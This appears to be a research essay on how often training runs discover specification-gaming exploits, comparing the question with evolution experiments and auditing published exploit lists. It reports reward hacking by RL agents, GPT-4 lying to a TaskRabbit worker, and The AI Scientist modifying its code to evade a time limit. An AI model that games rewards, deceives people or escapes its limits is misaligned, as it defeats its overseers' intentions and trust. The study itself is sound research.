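With all nine rewards, the 95% interval for the share of populations that evolve EQU is about 32% to 61%. With a reward for EQU alone, the interval's upper end is only about 7%, so luck can't plausibly explain the difference. If Lenski and colleagues had run three populations per environment instead of 50, there would have been about a 16% chance that none evolved EQU even with all nine rewards, in which case the two environments would have looked the same.

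The populations rewarded only for EQU failed because an organism that had most of what EQU requires gained nothing from it, so selection did not preserve partial solutions. These populations tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, against 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards, because their programs tended to be shorter and to copy themselves faster.

The 360 populations in the second row come from 36 environments with ten populations each. Each environment left out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved at least once in every environment, so no simpler function or pair of them was indispensable. Ten populations are too few to rank the environments, because one success in ten is compatible with a run frequency from 0.3% to 45%.

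The same reasoning applies to exploits. In Q\*bert, the points for each cube lead an agent towards the end of a round, where the bug can happen. If reaching a bug required a long stretch of play that earned no points, even a very large number of runs might miss it.

### Different routes to the same function

Avida can record every birth, so Lenski and colleagues traced the full line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism that computed EQU. In the population they studied most closely, this line contained 111 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 left it unchanged.

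One of the harmful steps, the 110th, came immediately before the discovery. It destroyed the organism's ability to compute NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genome. The next step, a single mutation, produced EQU. When the researchers undid the 110th mutation in the new organism, it could no longer compute EQU, so the harmful change had been necessary.

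In the other populations, the first organism with EQU appeared between 51 and 721 steps from the ancestor. The final step was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in the other four. A harmful mutation came immediately before the final step in five populations, and in three of those EQU depended on it.

Training methods that discard poor performers could therefore miss some discoveries, which may be why one of the searches in the simulated running task produced no cartwheels. A saved state from just before a discovery can also look like a failure, so restarting training from it requires saving states at regular intervals, not only when the score improves.

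Lenski and colleagues classified organisms by what they could compute, regardless of how they computed it. Without this rule, the 23 populations that evolved EQU would count as 23 different outcomes, because the number of instructions that EQU required ranged from 17 to 43. Exploits need a similar rule, since two runs that freeze a round of Q\*bert by different moves might count as one exploit or two. Researchers should choose the rule before looking at the runs.

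### Twelve flasks and an unintended food

Richard Lenski's laboratory started the long-term evolution experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. All came from a single ancestor and were genetically identical, apart from a neutral marker in half of them. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample that can later be revived.

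The medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. When oxygen is present, *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate because it doesn't carry it into the cell. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had found that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria. Laboratories kept using the recipe with far more citrate than the bacteria needed, which accidentally left a large potential reward in the bacteria's environment.

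One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and the researchers nearly missed it. In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, its flask was much cloudier than the others. Cloudiness had always been a sign of contamination before, so they ended the population, although tests had found no clear evidence of a foreign species. They restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. About three weeks later it turned cloudy again, and this time they tested the bacteria and found that they could grow on citrate alone. Genetic markers confirmed that the bacteria descended from the original strain.

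The restart worked because the frozen sample already contained some citrate users. If the laboratory had gone back to generation 30,000 instead, the trait might have disappeared permanently. Blount later restarted six populations from that generation, and none regained the trait within 3,700 generations. Researchers who train neural networks could similarly lose a rare behavior if they assume that runs with strange scores are broken and delete them.

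The trait also arose earlier than the cloudiness suggested. The team tested 1,280 individual bacteria from seven frozen samples and found no citrate users up to generation 31,000, about 0.5% at generation 31,500, 15% and 19% in the next two samples, and only 1.1% at generation 33,000. If they tested the same number of bacteria from each sample, about 180, the 0.5% was a single bacterium, and a sample with 1% citrate users would have produced none about 16% of the time. The trait may therefore have arisen somewhat before generation 31,500.

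Competition probably caused the fall from 19% to 1.1%. The first citrate users were very poor at using citrate, and other bacteria in the flask may have gained a more beneficial mutation. The citrate users took over only after further mutations had improved the trait. A rare innovation can therefore nearly disappear from a run before it becomes common.

The researchers also tested the other 11 populations, mostly with samples from generation 41,500. None of 220 cultures grew without glucose, and none of more than 3,500 individual bacteria could use citrate. One population in 12 therefore evolved citrate use, which gives an interval of about 0.2% to 38% for the fraction of populations that would do so. As with training runs, the count depends on when it is taken. At generation 30,000, it was probably zero of 12.

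### Replaying one population's history

The trait may have taken so long to evolve, and evolved in only one flask, because it needed a single very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population. Or it may have needed earlier mutations that made the decisive one possible or more likely, which biologists call historical contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) points out that "contingency" is ambiguous, because it can mean an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one. The trait's appearance in 1 of 12 populations fits both meanings equally well.

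*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) used replay experiments to test whether citrate use needed only a rare mutation or depended on the population's earlier history. In a replay experiment, researchers restart evolution from saved earlier states and see how often an outcome recurs. The idea comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that replaying the "tape of life" would produce a very different living world. Bacteria from every generation should gain citrate use equally often if it needed only a rare mutation, whereas those from later generations should gain it more often if it depended on history.

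They made three experiments, all with bacteria from the population that had evolved the trait:

- In the first, they founded 72 populations, six from each of 12 time points, and kept them under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations.
- In the second, they spread about 390 million cells on each of 340 plates that contained citrate but no glucose, and waited 59 days.
- In the third, they did the same with 2,800 plates, 10 to 20 billion cells on each, and a wait of 45 days.

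| Generation of the starting bacteria | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Total | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

Blount and colleagues tested whether the successes tended to come from later generations. For each experiment, they redistributed the successes at random among the starting generations a million times and counted how often the average starting generation was at least as late as the one observed. The probabilities were 0.9%, 0.07% and 8%. The third result is the weakest because two successes came from generation 20,000. The combined probability for the three experiments was below 0.01%, so they rejected the hypothesis that the trait was equally likely to evolve at every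 point in the population's history.

A rough calculation from the original experiment supports the same conclusion. By generation 31,500, its 12 populations had evolved for a combined 378,000 generations and produced the trait once. The 72 populations of the first replay evolved for a combined 266,000 generations or so. At the same rate, they should have produced the trait about 0.7 times, but they produced it four times.

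The team counted how many times citrate use had arisen independently. In the third experiment, seven of the eight successful plates grew several colonies of citrate users, and one plate had 137. Colonies on one plate could all descend from a single mutant, so the team counted each plate once. The counts for the cartwheeling agents and the aircraft brake needed the same correction.

The team tested 20 individual bacteria from the generation 20,000 sample, with ten plates each, and both successes came from descendants of the same bacterium. This is what one would expect if only some members of the population already had the helpful earlier mutations.

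### How rare is very rare?

Replays on plates also allow an estimate of the mutation rate. If $N$ is the number of cells in a culture and $P_0$ is the share of cultures that produce no mutant, the rate per cell and generation is

$$\mu = \frac{-\ln P_0}{N}$$

Blount and colleagues grew 40 new cultures from each of seven bacteria whose descendants had gained the ability to use citrate in a replay, with about 11 billion cells per culture. Two of the 280 cultures produced citrate users, a rate of about $6.6 \times 10^{-13}$. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor. If the expected number were three, there would be a 5% chance of finding none, so the ancestor's rate is probably at most $3 / (8.4 \times 10^{12})$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$.

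The bacteria with the right history were therefore at least about twice as likely to gain the trait, and probably much more. Even for them it was extremely rare, and a typical mutation of one letter of DNA in *E. coli* happens about 800 times as often. To check whether the later bacteria mutated faster in general, the researchers measured the rate of an unrelated mutation in the same seven bacteria and in the ancestor. The two rates were within 1% of each other.

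According to Blount, later sequencing showed that a stretch of DNA had been duplicated. The duplication put the gene for a citrate transporter, which had been silent in the presence of oxygen, under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Extra copies of the new arrangement then strengthened the trait. He concludes that at least two earlier mutations had prepared the way.

All of these replays started from the one population that had succeeded, so they show how its chance of success rose over time, but not whether the chances of the other 11 had also risen. Replays from the frozen samples of an unsuccessful population would test that.

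### A faster way to the same trait

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that citrate use was rare only because of how Lenski's experiment works. They distinguish a screen, in which both the mutant and its parent can grow, from direct selection, in which only the mutant can. In Lenski's flasks, all the bacteria receive fresh glucose each day. Van Hofwegen and colleagues instead gave their bacteria citrate as the only food, or citrate with just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations. They transferred the cultures with extra food to fresh medium only once a week.

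They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and improvements followed within 100 generations. The mutations were the same kind as those in Lenski's population, and a strain without the transporter gene never gained the ability to use citrate. They concluded that the trait's rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

The strains and media that produced the 46 mutants make the comparison with Lenski's bacteria less direct. Thirty-six mutants came from the laboratory strain K-12 and its derivatives, and 10 came from the B strains, which include Lenski's ancestor. Six of those 10 came from the ancestor itself, all after 63 days, or about 60 generations at one transfer a week. Only one of the six came from the medium with the same glucose and citrate levels as Lenski's. The 46 are also only the successes, and calculating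 the fraction of cultures that succeeded requires the number that the team started.

The result still seriously undermines 1 in 12 as a measure of how hard it is for *E. coli* to gain the trait. The same ancestor needed about 60 generations under one regime, while 11 of 12 populations still lacked the trait after 40,000 generations under the other.

Direct selection by itself doesn't explain why Van Hofwegen and colleagues succeeded so quickly. The citrate plates in the second and third replay experiments also selected directly for citrate use, since only citrate users can grow on them. Yet 480 cultures of the ancestor produced no citrate users, and bacteria from later generations succeeded more often under the same conditions. Van Hofwegen and colleagues' liquid cultures may have helped because a weak mutant could survive, reach the next flask and improve there, whereas on a plate it had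 to form a visible colony.

Later research on Lenski's bacteria suggests why his daily transfers were so unfavourable to such mutants. The earliest citrate users barely grew for many hours after the glucose ran out, so they had little time to benefit before the next transfer. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023), access to citrate was harmful at first and became slightly useful only after the population had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product that other cells release. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) identified one of the mutations involved. This mutation improved growth on acetate and helped the weak citrate trait survive. It became harmful once the trait had improved, and further mutations then reversed its effect.

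Competition also mattered, because large beneficial mutations became rarer as the populations adapted, so a weak citrate user was less likely to lose out to a rival with a bigger advantage. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the innovation depended on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides". They still said it was unclear why the trait had taken so long to evolve and had done so in only one of the 12 populations after 30 years.

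On this account, history affected both how often a mutant arose and whether it survived, which brings the two sides closer together. Both now attribute much of the delay to the conditions in the flasks, but they still disagree about how much the earlier mutations mattered. Minnich and Hovde restated their case in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), and noted that no other population in Lenski's experiment had gained the trait in another 20 years.

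The dispute suggests that the share of runs that find an exploit depends on more than the exploit itself. Similarly, in the ice hockey study, changing the reward produced strategies that the ordinary runs had missed. Rewarding an exploit directly can show that a system is able to learn it, but not how often it will do so in ordinary training.

### A virus that found another way in

The third experiment has the largest count. In *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation*, Meyer, Dobias and colleagues (2012) studied phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli* and normally attaches to a protein on the cell's surface called LamB. The virus evolved together with its host in 96 cultures, and in 24 of them it gained the ability to use a different protein, OmpF. The run frequency is 25%, with an interval of about 17% to 35%.

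*Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022) reports two later repeats of the experiment with the same laboratory methods, each of which produced the new ability in 3 of 12 cultures. Agreement this exact is partly luck, because 3 of 12 alone is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 5% to 57%. But other people repeated this experiment with the same protocol and reported a count, which no one has done for the box-surfing or Q\*bert results.

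Each day, the researchers put samples from every culture on a layer of bacteria without LamB. Only viruses that can enter through another protein kill these bacteria and leave a clear spot. The test detects such viruses once there are about 500 per millilitre, so a culture with no clear spots could still contain fewer than that.

The 2022 study then tested whether the virus could skip an earlier stage of its evolution. In the original cultures, the host often evolved resistance by producing less LamB, which favored viruses that could enter another way. The researchers started 12 cultures with bacteria that were already resistant in this way, and the virus did not gain the new ability in any of them. If the true frequency were still 25%, this would happen only about 3% of the time ($0.75^{12}$), so they concluded that starting with resistant bacteria had lowered the frequency.

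That 3% is based on an ordinary frequency of exactly 25%. If the frequency were about 17%, the lower end of the interval, twelve failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and more cultures would have made it stronger.

The result also matters for studying box surfing in the hide-and-seek game. The phage cultures show that skipping an earlier stage can make a discovery less frequent. Starting new seekers against hiders that already lock the ramps could therefore make box surfing rarer, because the seekers may need something they learn in the earlier stage.

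Small differences in the starting state matter too. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* compared three versions of the virus that could not use OmpF. The two with an extra mutation that made a viral protein more stable were less likely to evolve the ability to use it. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports an evolution experiment with *E. coli* in which history also limited how the bacteria could diversify.

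### What carries over to training runs

The practice of running a fixed number of replicates carries over directly to training runs. The number needed depends on how rare the outcome is. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a team needs 5 runs if it is as common as EQU, 11 if it is as common as the new phage receptor, and 35 if it occurs in one run in 12. These numbers suit a team that wants to know whether an exploit exists. Measuring how often it occurs takes more runs, as the wide intervals above show.

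Stating a detection test in advance is also useful for training runs. The test should detect the behaviour itself, as the bacterial lawn does for the virus and the check of all 32 digits does for EQU. Indirect signs, such as a cloudy flask or an unusually high score, can help in deciding which flasks or runs to examine. Runs that look normal should be tested too, because the citrate users in the bacterial experiment had been in the flask for more than 1,500 generations before anyone noticed them.

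Restarting from a saved state is easier in software than with frozen samples. It takes a copy of the training run's parameters and of any running averages that the algorithm keeps. The Q\*bert experiment had already saved each run's policy at the "1 hour" mark, when none of the three runs had found the bug. Restarting each policy ten times with new seeds would show whether one of them was already more likely to find the bug, or whether all three had the same small chance. Most successes would come from one policy in the first case and be spread over all three in the second.

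Software also allows an exact replay for a researcher who fixes every source of randomness, and who can then change one event and see what follows. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 feature article, Lenski described an experiment of this kind in Avida. The software tested the effect of each new mutation before allowing or blocking it. Researchers using evolution strategies could similarly remove the first few copies that trigger a bug and check whether the exploit still develops.

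### What does not carry over

A flask holds hundreds of millions of bacteria, and several types can coexist in it. The citrate users were a small minority for a long time before they took over, and even then some bacteria without the trait survived. Most deep reinforcement learning trains a single policy, so it has no equivalent of a trait carried by 1% of a population. An evolution strategy has none either, because it merges its best copies after every round and a copy with a new trick can't persist as a minority.

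Bacteria and learning algorithms also differ in how they produce variation. Most bacteria inherit an exact copy of their parent's genes, and a mutation usually changes one place, so Blount and colleagues could express rarity as a rate per cell and apply it to cultures of any size. An evolution strategy changes all 1.7 million parameters of a Q\*bert network at once in every copy, by an amount that depends on the step size. Gradient-based methods mostly explore by trying different actions. Each update changes the policy, and with it the chance of finding a bug, so a rate per game measured early in training may be useless later.

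Machine learning's advantage over the bacterial experiments is speed. Lenski's laboratory waited about 15 years for one success in 12 populations, and the first replay, at 6.6 generations a day, took about a year and a half. Each Q\*bert run took ten hours on 400 processors. Fifty runs, the number Lenski and colleagues ran in Avida, would have taken about three weeks on the same processors.

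## How often do lists of specification gaming say how many runs found the exploit?

Lists of specification gaming almost never include the number of runs that found an exploit. The best-known table has no column for it, and none of the 26 stories in a large collection from 2026 gives both the number of training runs and the number that showed the behaviour. These lists show that many kinds of loophole exist, but not how likely a run is to find one.

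### Krakovna's table

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a list of examples of specification gaming in April 2018. She combined several earlier lists, put every case into the same format and invited readers to send more through an online form. The list began with about 30 examples, and Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in a 2020 post.

A copy of the *Specification Gaming Examples* table saved in April 2024 has 62 entries and no column for the number of runs or seeds, or for how anyone noticed the behaviour. Its eight columns give the title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source and a link to it, and the person or list that supplied the example and a link to them. The live table may have changed since.

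The descriptions in these lists rarely include the number of runs that found the exploit. A few contain a vague phrase about frequency, but the phrases refer to different things. Hiders in a hide-and-seek game ran away endlessly "in rare cases", which is ambiguous. An agent trained inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom stopped the monsters from shooting "in some rollouts", which are games played by one agent. In a strategy game, "several AIs" evolved ways to crash the program, where "several" is the number of players in a population.

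The table has a column for evidence that a behaviour occurred, and 28 of the 62 entries have a link in it. This suits the table's purpose, because a single video is enough to prove that a boat went in circles. But the video can't show whether a second boat trained the same way would have done so too.

The 62 entries are not all independent either, because they come from 52 original sources. Some sources have two or three entries, while the single entry for hide-and-seek covers four exploits. The sources include a tweet, a forum comment and three YouTube videos, whose authors had little reason to mention how many runs they made. For a few entries, there was no training run to count. In the space game Elite Dangerous, for example, computer-controlled pilots acquired overpowered weapons, apparently because of a networking fault.

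A reader who follows an entry to its source can even get the wrong denominator. The table gives Feldt's 1998 paper as the original source for the aircraft brake, so a reader could easily assume that some of the paper's 80 runs found the exploit, but all of them came after the repair.

The list's growth is also a poor measure of how often exploits occur, because the dates of its sources mostly reflect when people were sending in examples. Twenty-five of the 62 entries have sources from 2018 or 2019, and only one has a later source. Researchers kept finding exploits after 2019, and the table is missing several from 2022 to 2024 that appear in *AI Finds A Way*.

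### Stories from the researchers themselves

*AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, has 26 stories from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved. The other ten come from interviews and publications, and the editors sometimes contacted the authors for more detail. Six of the 26 are also in Krakovna's table, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

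The editors also wanted the stories to be historically accurate, and checking changed one of them considerably. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The press presented this as a model deciding by itself to hire a human. Dharna and colleagues found in the full report that the researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and typed in the messages. The model did invent the lie it told the worker, that it had impaired vision.

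They did not check the number of runs in the same way. The word "seed" appears twice in the 26 stories, once for the code that a system starts from and once as a verb. The closest thing to a count is "in one run", from the story of The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out experiments and write papers about them. In that run, the system changed its own program so that the program kept relaunching itself and crashed.

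The same example also comes closest to having a denominator. The AI Scientist produced hundreds of papers in a week, and its developers noticed that it "occasionally" tried to get around its time limit. If they had counted the papers and the attempts, readers could have calculated the share of projects in which this one system tried it, but not the share of training runs that produced such a system.

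### The boat race

The boat race is one of the best-known examples of specification gaming, and it appears in both lists and in DeepMind's post. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean good racing.

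The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

A simple model shows why this worked. Suppose that every target is worth the same, that the course has $N$ of them which the boat can hit once each, and that a lap of the lagoon takes $T$ seconds. In a game of $L$ seconds, circling beats finishing the course if

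$$\frac{3L}{T} > N$$

With 60 targets on the course, the boat would need more than 20 laps. OpenAI doesn't publish these numbers, but it reports that the loop scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. An agent that races properly has therefore learned a lower-scoring strategy, and further training might lead it to the loop in the lagoon.

This makes it plausible that many runs would end up circling, but the post doesn't show that they did. It refers to "an RL agent" and "our agent", and doesn't report how many runs there were or how the researchers noticed the problem. The 20% is a difference in average score, not the share of runs or episodes in which the agent circled.

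OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, where a score 20% above the human average would look like excellent driving. Counting the runs that found the exploit would therefore require a direct test, such as whether the boat finishes the race and how many times it hits the same target.

Later accounts differ from OpenAI's on the set-up, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment and count how many runs find the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games, but OpenAI says it used Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents.

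### Twelve stories checked for counts

A small audit checked how much a reader can learn from *AI Finds A Way* about how many runs found each exploit. It covers the 12 stories, from the collection's two chapters on exploits, in which reinforcement learning or evolution produced an agent, a controller or a circuit. It excludes stories about language models and one about an image-translation program. The tally is new and unpublished, and a different selection rule would give a different sample.

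For the boat race, box surfing and the evolved radio, the table also uses the original publications. In the other nine rows, "not stated" means only that the collection has no figure, though the original papers may have one.

| Story | What happened | Runs made | Runs that found it | How researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Boat circled in a lagoon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
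| StarCraft II, shields | Agents let enemy shields recover, then damaged them again | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Robot hand | Claw moved in front of an object and seemed to hold it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| PAIRED | Program that set the difficulty favoured one of two learners | Not stated | Not stated | Training failed, and one learner faced stronger forces |
| Pokémon Red | Agent stayed by animated water and flowers | Not stated | Not stated | The agent stopped exploring |
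| Hide-and-seek | Seekers surfed on boxes | 3 main runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Walking humanoid | Body fell over and slid along on its hips | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Doom in a learned model | Agent moved so that monsters didn't shoot | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| StarCraft II, control | Agents left the area and the game's built-in AI took over | Not stated | Not stated | Researchers looked at the behaviour |
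| Evolved radio | Circuit amplified signals from nearby computers | 20 | "Some", at most 10 | Oscilloscope |
| Minecraft | Agent got rewards for items it had not crafted | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NetHack | Agent hallucinated that it had reached its goal | Not stated | Not stated | Researchers analysed recorded games |

Two of the 12 stories give a number of runs, and none gives an exact number of runs that found the exploit. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about 26% of all such stories giving an exact count. Readers can work out a count of one run in three for the Q\*bert bug, which isn't in this collection.

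The five stories that explain how the researchers noticed the exploit suggest why it is hard to count the runs that found it. In two, training visibly went wrong. The developer of the Pokémon agent rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had seen. The agent left the first room and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. In PAIRED, one program adjusts the difficulty of a task for two learners and receives a reward based on the gap between their scores. When the researchers tried it on a simulated robot, training failed, and the program seemed to apply much stronger forces to one learner than to the other.

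In the other three, the score looked good. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft experiments, recalls that the reward was rising and the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at the behaviour. The agents had left the area where they controlled their soldiers, so the game's own fairly competent program had taken over and was winning the battles. The evolved radio had a nearly perfect score, and the problem was found only when someone connected an oscilloscope. Training software automatically records the reward of every run, but not whether the agents fought their own battles.

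The NetHack story gives the agent's success rate as 40%, which a reader could mistake for the share of runs that found the exploit. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. It instead stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Every monster then changed its appearance at each step, and the environment recorded a success when a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle.

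Suppose, for illustration, that the game picks each appearance evenly from 400 kinds of monster, and that the agent spends 200 steps beside one. The chance that the Oracle appears at least once is then

$$1-\left(\frac{399}{400}\right)^{200} \approx 39\%$$

An agent that used the trick in every game could therefore succeed in only about 40% of them. The same figure could arise whether every training run learned the trick or only one did.

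### Why the counts are missing

Both lists collect surprising behaviour. Dharna and colleagues concentrate on cases that came up during research on something else, and mostly leave out staged tests of whether a system will misbehave. A team running such a test would probably count how often the system cheats, but a team that wanted an agent to play Pokémon had a reason to remove the loophole and little reason to train more agents with it still there.

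As in digital evolution, many of these surprises come from early runs, which published results tend to leave out. In at least four of the 12 stories, an exploit appeared in an initial version or first experiment: the stories about endless running in hide-and-seek, the Doom agent, the StarCraft agents that handed over control, and the Pokémon agent.

Repeating a run to see how often an exploit appears may be too expensive, and in one case repeating the behaviour on real hardware was dangerous. Reinforcement learning produced a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using magnetic coils designed for another purpose, which put a lot of strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would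 eventually break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and trained it again.

Retelling can also remove the number of runs, as it did with the Q\*bert bug. *AI Finds A Way* leaves out the 20 runs behind the evolved radio and describes the process simply as having "produced a circuit" that scored almost perfectly.

One example is enough to prove that a loophole exists. If an agent gets a reward for an item in Minecraft without crafting it, the reward function has a fault, no matter how many runs find it.

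### The case for lists without counts

Krakovna defends her list by pointing to the number of different loopholes. When people hear about one case, they often respond that the designer could simply have closed that loophole. She argues that any single loophole seems obvious in hindsight but 50 are much less so, and that seeing them together helps readers understand that fixing them one at a time doesn't scale. She also thinks the list spread because it is fun to read and has a standard format.

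In a related argument, Krakovna and colleagues say in their post that specification gaming is a good sign for someone designing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to reach the stated objective. But it is a problem for someone who wants the intended result, and better algorithms can make it worse. They say the list shows "the sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game an objective.

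That argument doesn't depend on how many runs found each exploit. Fifty kinds of loophole are still fifty kinds if each appeared in one run out of a thousand. Dharna and colleagues similarly want to preserve accounts that would otherwise circulate as jokes and cautionary tales, and to help researchers anticipate problems. A designer who has read about the Pokémon agent will probably check how an animated background affects a novelty reward, without needing to know how many other agents got stuck there.

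The same works also make claims about frequency. Krakovna and colleagues write that "these behaviours are common" and mention the 60 or so examples in the same sentence. Dharna and colleagues write that AI algorithms "frequently" learn unexpected solutions. They compare the sliding humanoid with the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, and conclude that RL and evolutionary algorithms "routinely" discover similar exploits and that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception". Two similar cases can't establish a rule. These claims may well be true, but supporting them would require a count of all the runs, including those that found no exploit.

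A list of exploits shows little about how many runs found them. Suppose that 1,000 teams each train three runs in an environment with a loophole that 1% of runs find. About 3% of the teams, or 30, would see the exploit. If all 30 reported it, they could fill a list as long as Krakovna's was in 2018, although 99% of the runs had behaved normally. Lists also miss exploits, because some teams never look at their agents' behaviour or fix a problem without mentioning it, so a list's length is only a minimum for the number of exploits that have occurred.

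Readers need to know how many projects someone examined, including those with no exploit, to judge whether specification gaming is common in reinforcement learning research. They need to know how many identical runs there were to judge whether a particular agent is likely to cheat when someone trains it again.

Showing that one method finds an exploit and another doesn't requires counting how many runs of each found it. OpenAI's Minecraft agent learned first from videos of people playing and then through reinforcement learning. An agent that started from a broad range of videos learned to make items appear in its inventory without crafting them. An agent that had trained on the first few minutes of human games, where players reliably make basic tools, did not. The researchers suggested that the second agent had a stronger tendency to craft things properly. This explanation is reasonable,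 but if each agent had a 50% chance of learning the trick and the team ran each once, this pattern would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

The NetHack result raises a similar question. Earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick, and the researchers speculated that theirs was a more powerful search. Their agent received rewards from a model based on a language model's judgement of progress in the game. There is some further evidence that earlier methods had not found the trick. They often failed at the Oracle task altogether, so an agent that had learned it would probably have stood out. Still, estimating how much more likely the new method is to find the exploit requires the number of runs for each method.

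Claims that a fix worked also need a baseline, as in the ice hockey study. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. OpenAI's post doesn't include how often runs without feedback ended in the lagoon, so a few runs with feedback in which the boat didn't circle would be hard to interpret.

### What a usable entry would record

A usable entry would start with the number of runs that differed only in their seed and could have found the exploit, followed by the number that found it. It would also include the environment version, the training budget and, if known, when each run first found the exploit.

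The entry would also need to describe how researchers tested for the behaviour, and whether they tested every run or only the one that looked strange. If they ran test games with the trained policies, the number of games and the number that showed the exploit belong in a separate column.

Each figure should have a source, such as the paper, the researcher's memory or a calculation by the person who wrote the entry. "Not recorded" should be a different value from zero. For the Q\*bert bug, the entry could read: three runs, one with the bug, ten hours on 400 processors, 8 of 30 test games, with the run count inferred from published scores. For CoastRunners, nearly every field would be "not recorded", which would still help readers avoid treating the story as evidence of how often the exploit occurs.

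Finding run counts for old cases would take far more work than the lists have needed so far. When Krakovna's list had about 50 examples, she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it, and people who compiled earlier lists or sent in cases had done much of the work. The easiest solution is to ask for the numbers when someone submits an example, since that person often knows them or can look them up. Dharna and colleagues have set up a public repository for new stories, which could include fields for these numbers from the start. They could also ask the scientists behind their 16 first-hand accounts how many runs they made and whether they looked at every run.

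## Why did research on reproducibility compare scores and not strategies?

Researchers who studied reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning mostly wanted to know whether one algorithm is better than another, which they could answer by comparing scores. They trained the same algorithms many times and showed that ranking them from a few runs can be misleading. But they almost always summarized each run by its score, so their experiments show how much scores vary between seeds, but not how many seeds lead to a particular strategy.

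### Identical algorithms that looked different

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested two popular algorithms, DDPG and TRPO, on two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. They varied one hyperparameter at a time and averaged five runs per setting. On each body, they also compared two groups of five TRPO runs that differed only in their seeds. The groups' learning curves were significantly different on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper (p = 0.18).

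Islam and colleagues recommended averaging more than five runs, stating the number, publishing all hyperparameters and reporting every available metric. The four metrics they discuss are all computed from scores: the average return, its standard deviation, the maximum average return and the maximum return. They left the highest return of any single run out of their results because one unusual run can inflate it. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing algorithms, but a very high maximum would also lead a reader to a run like the one that found the Q\*bert bug.

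A month later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, by Peter Henderson and colleagues, described the same split on HalfCheetah with identical statistics. Three people worked on both papers, so this is almost certainly one experiment reported twice, not a replication. The result is also less strange than it looks, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would give a significant result for about six of them even though every run used the same algorithm.

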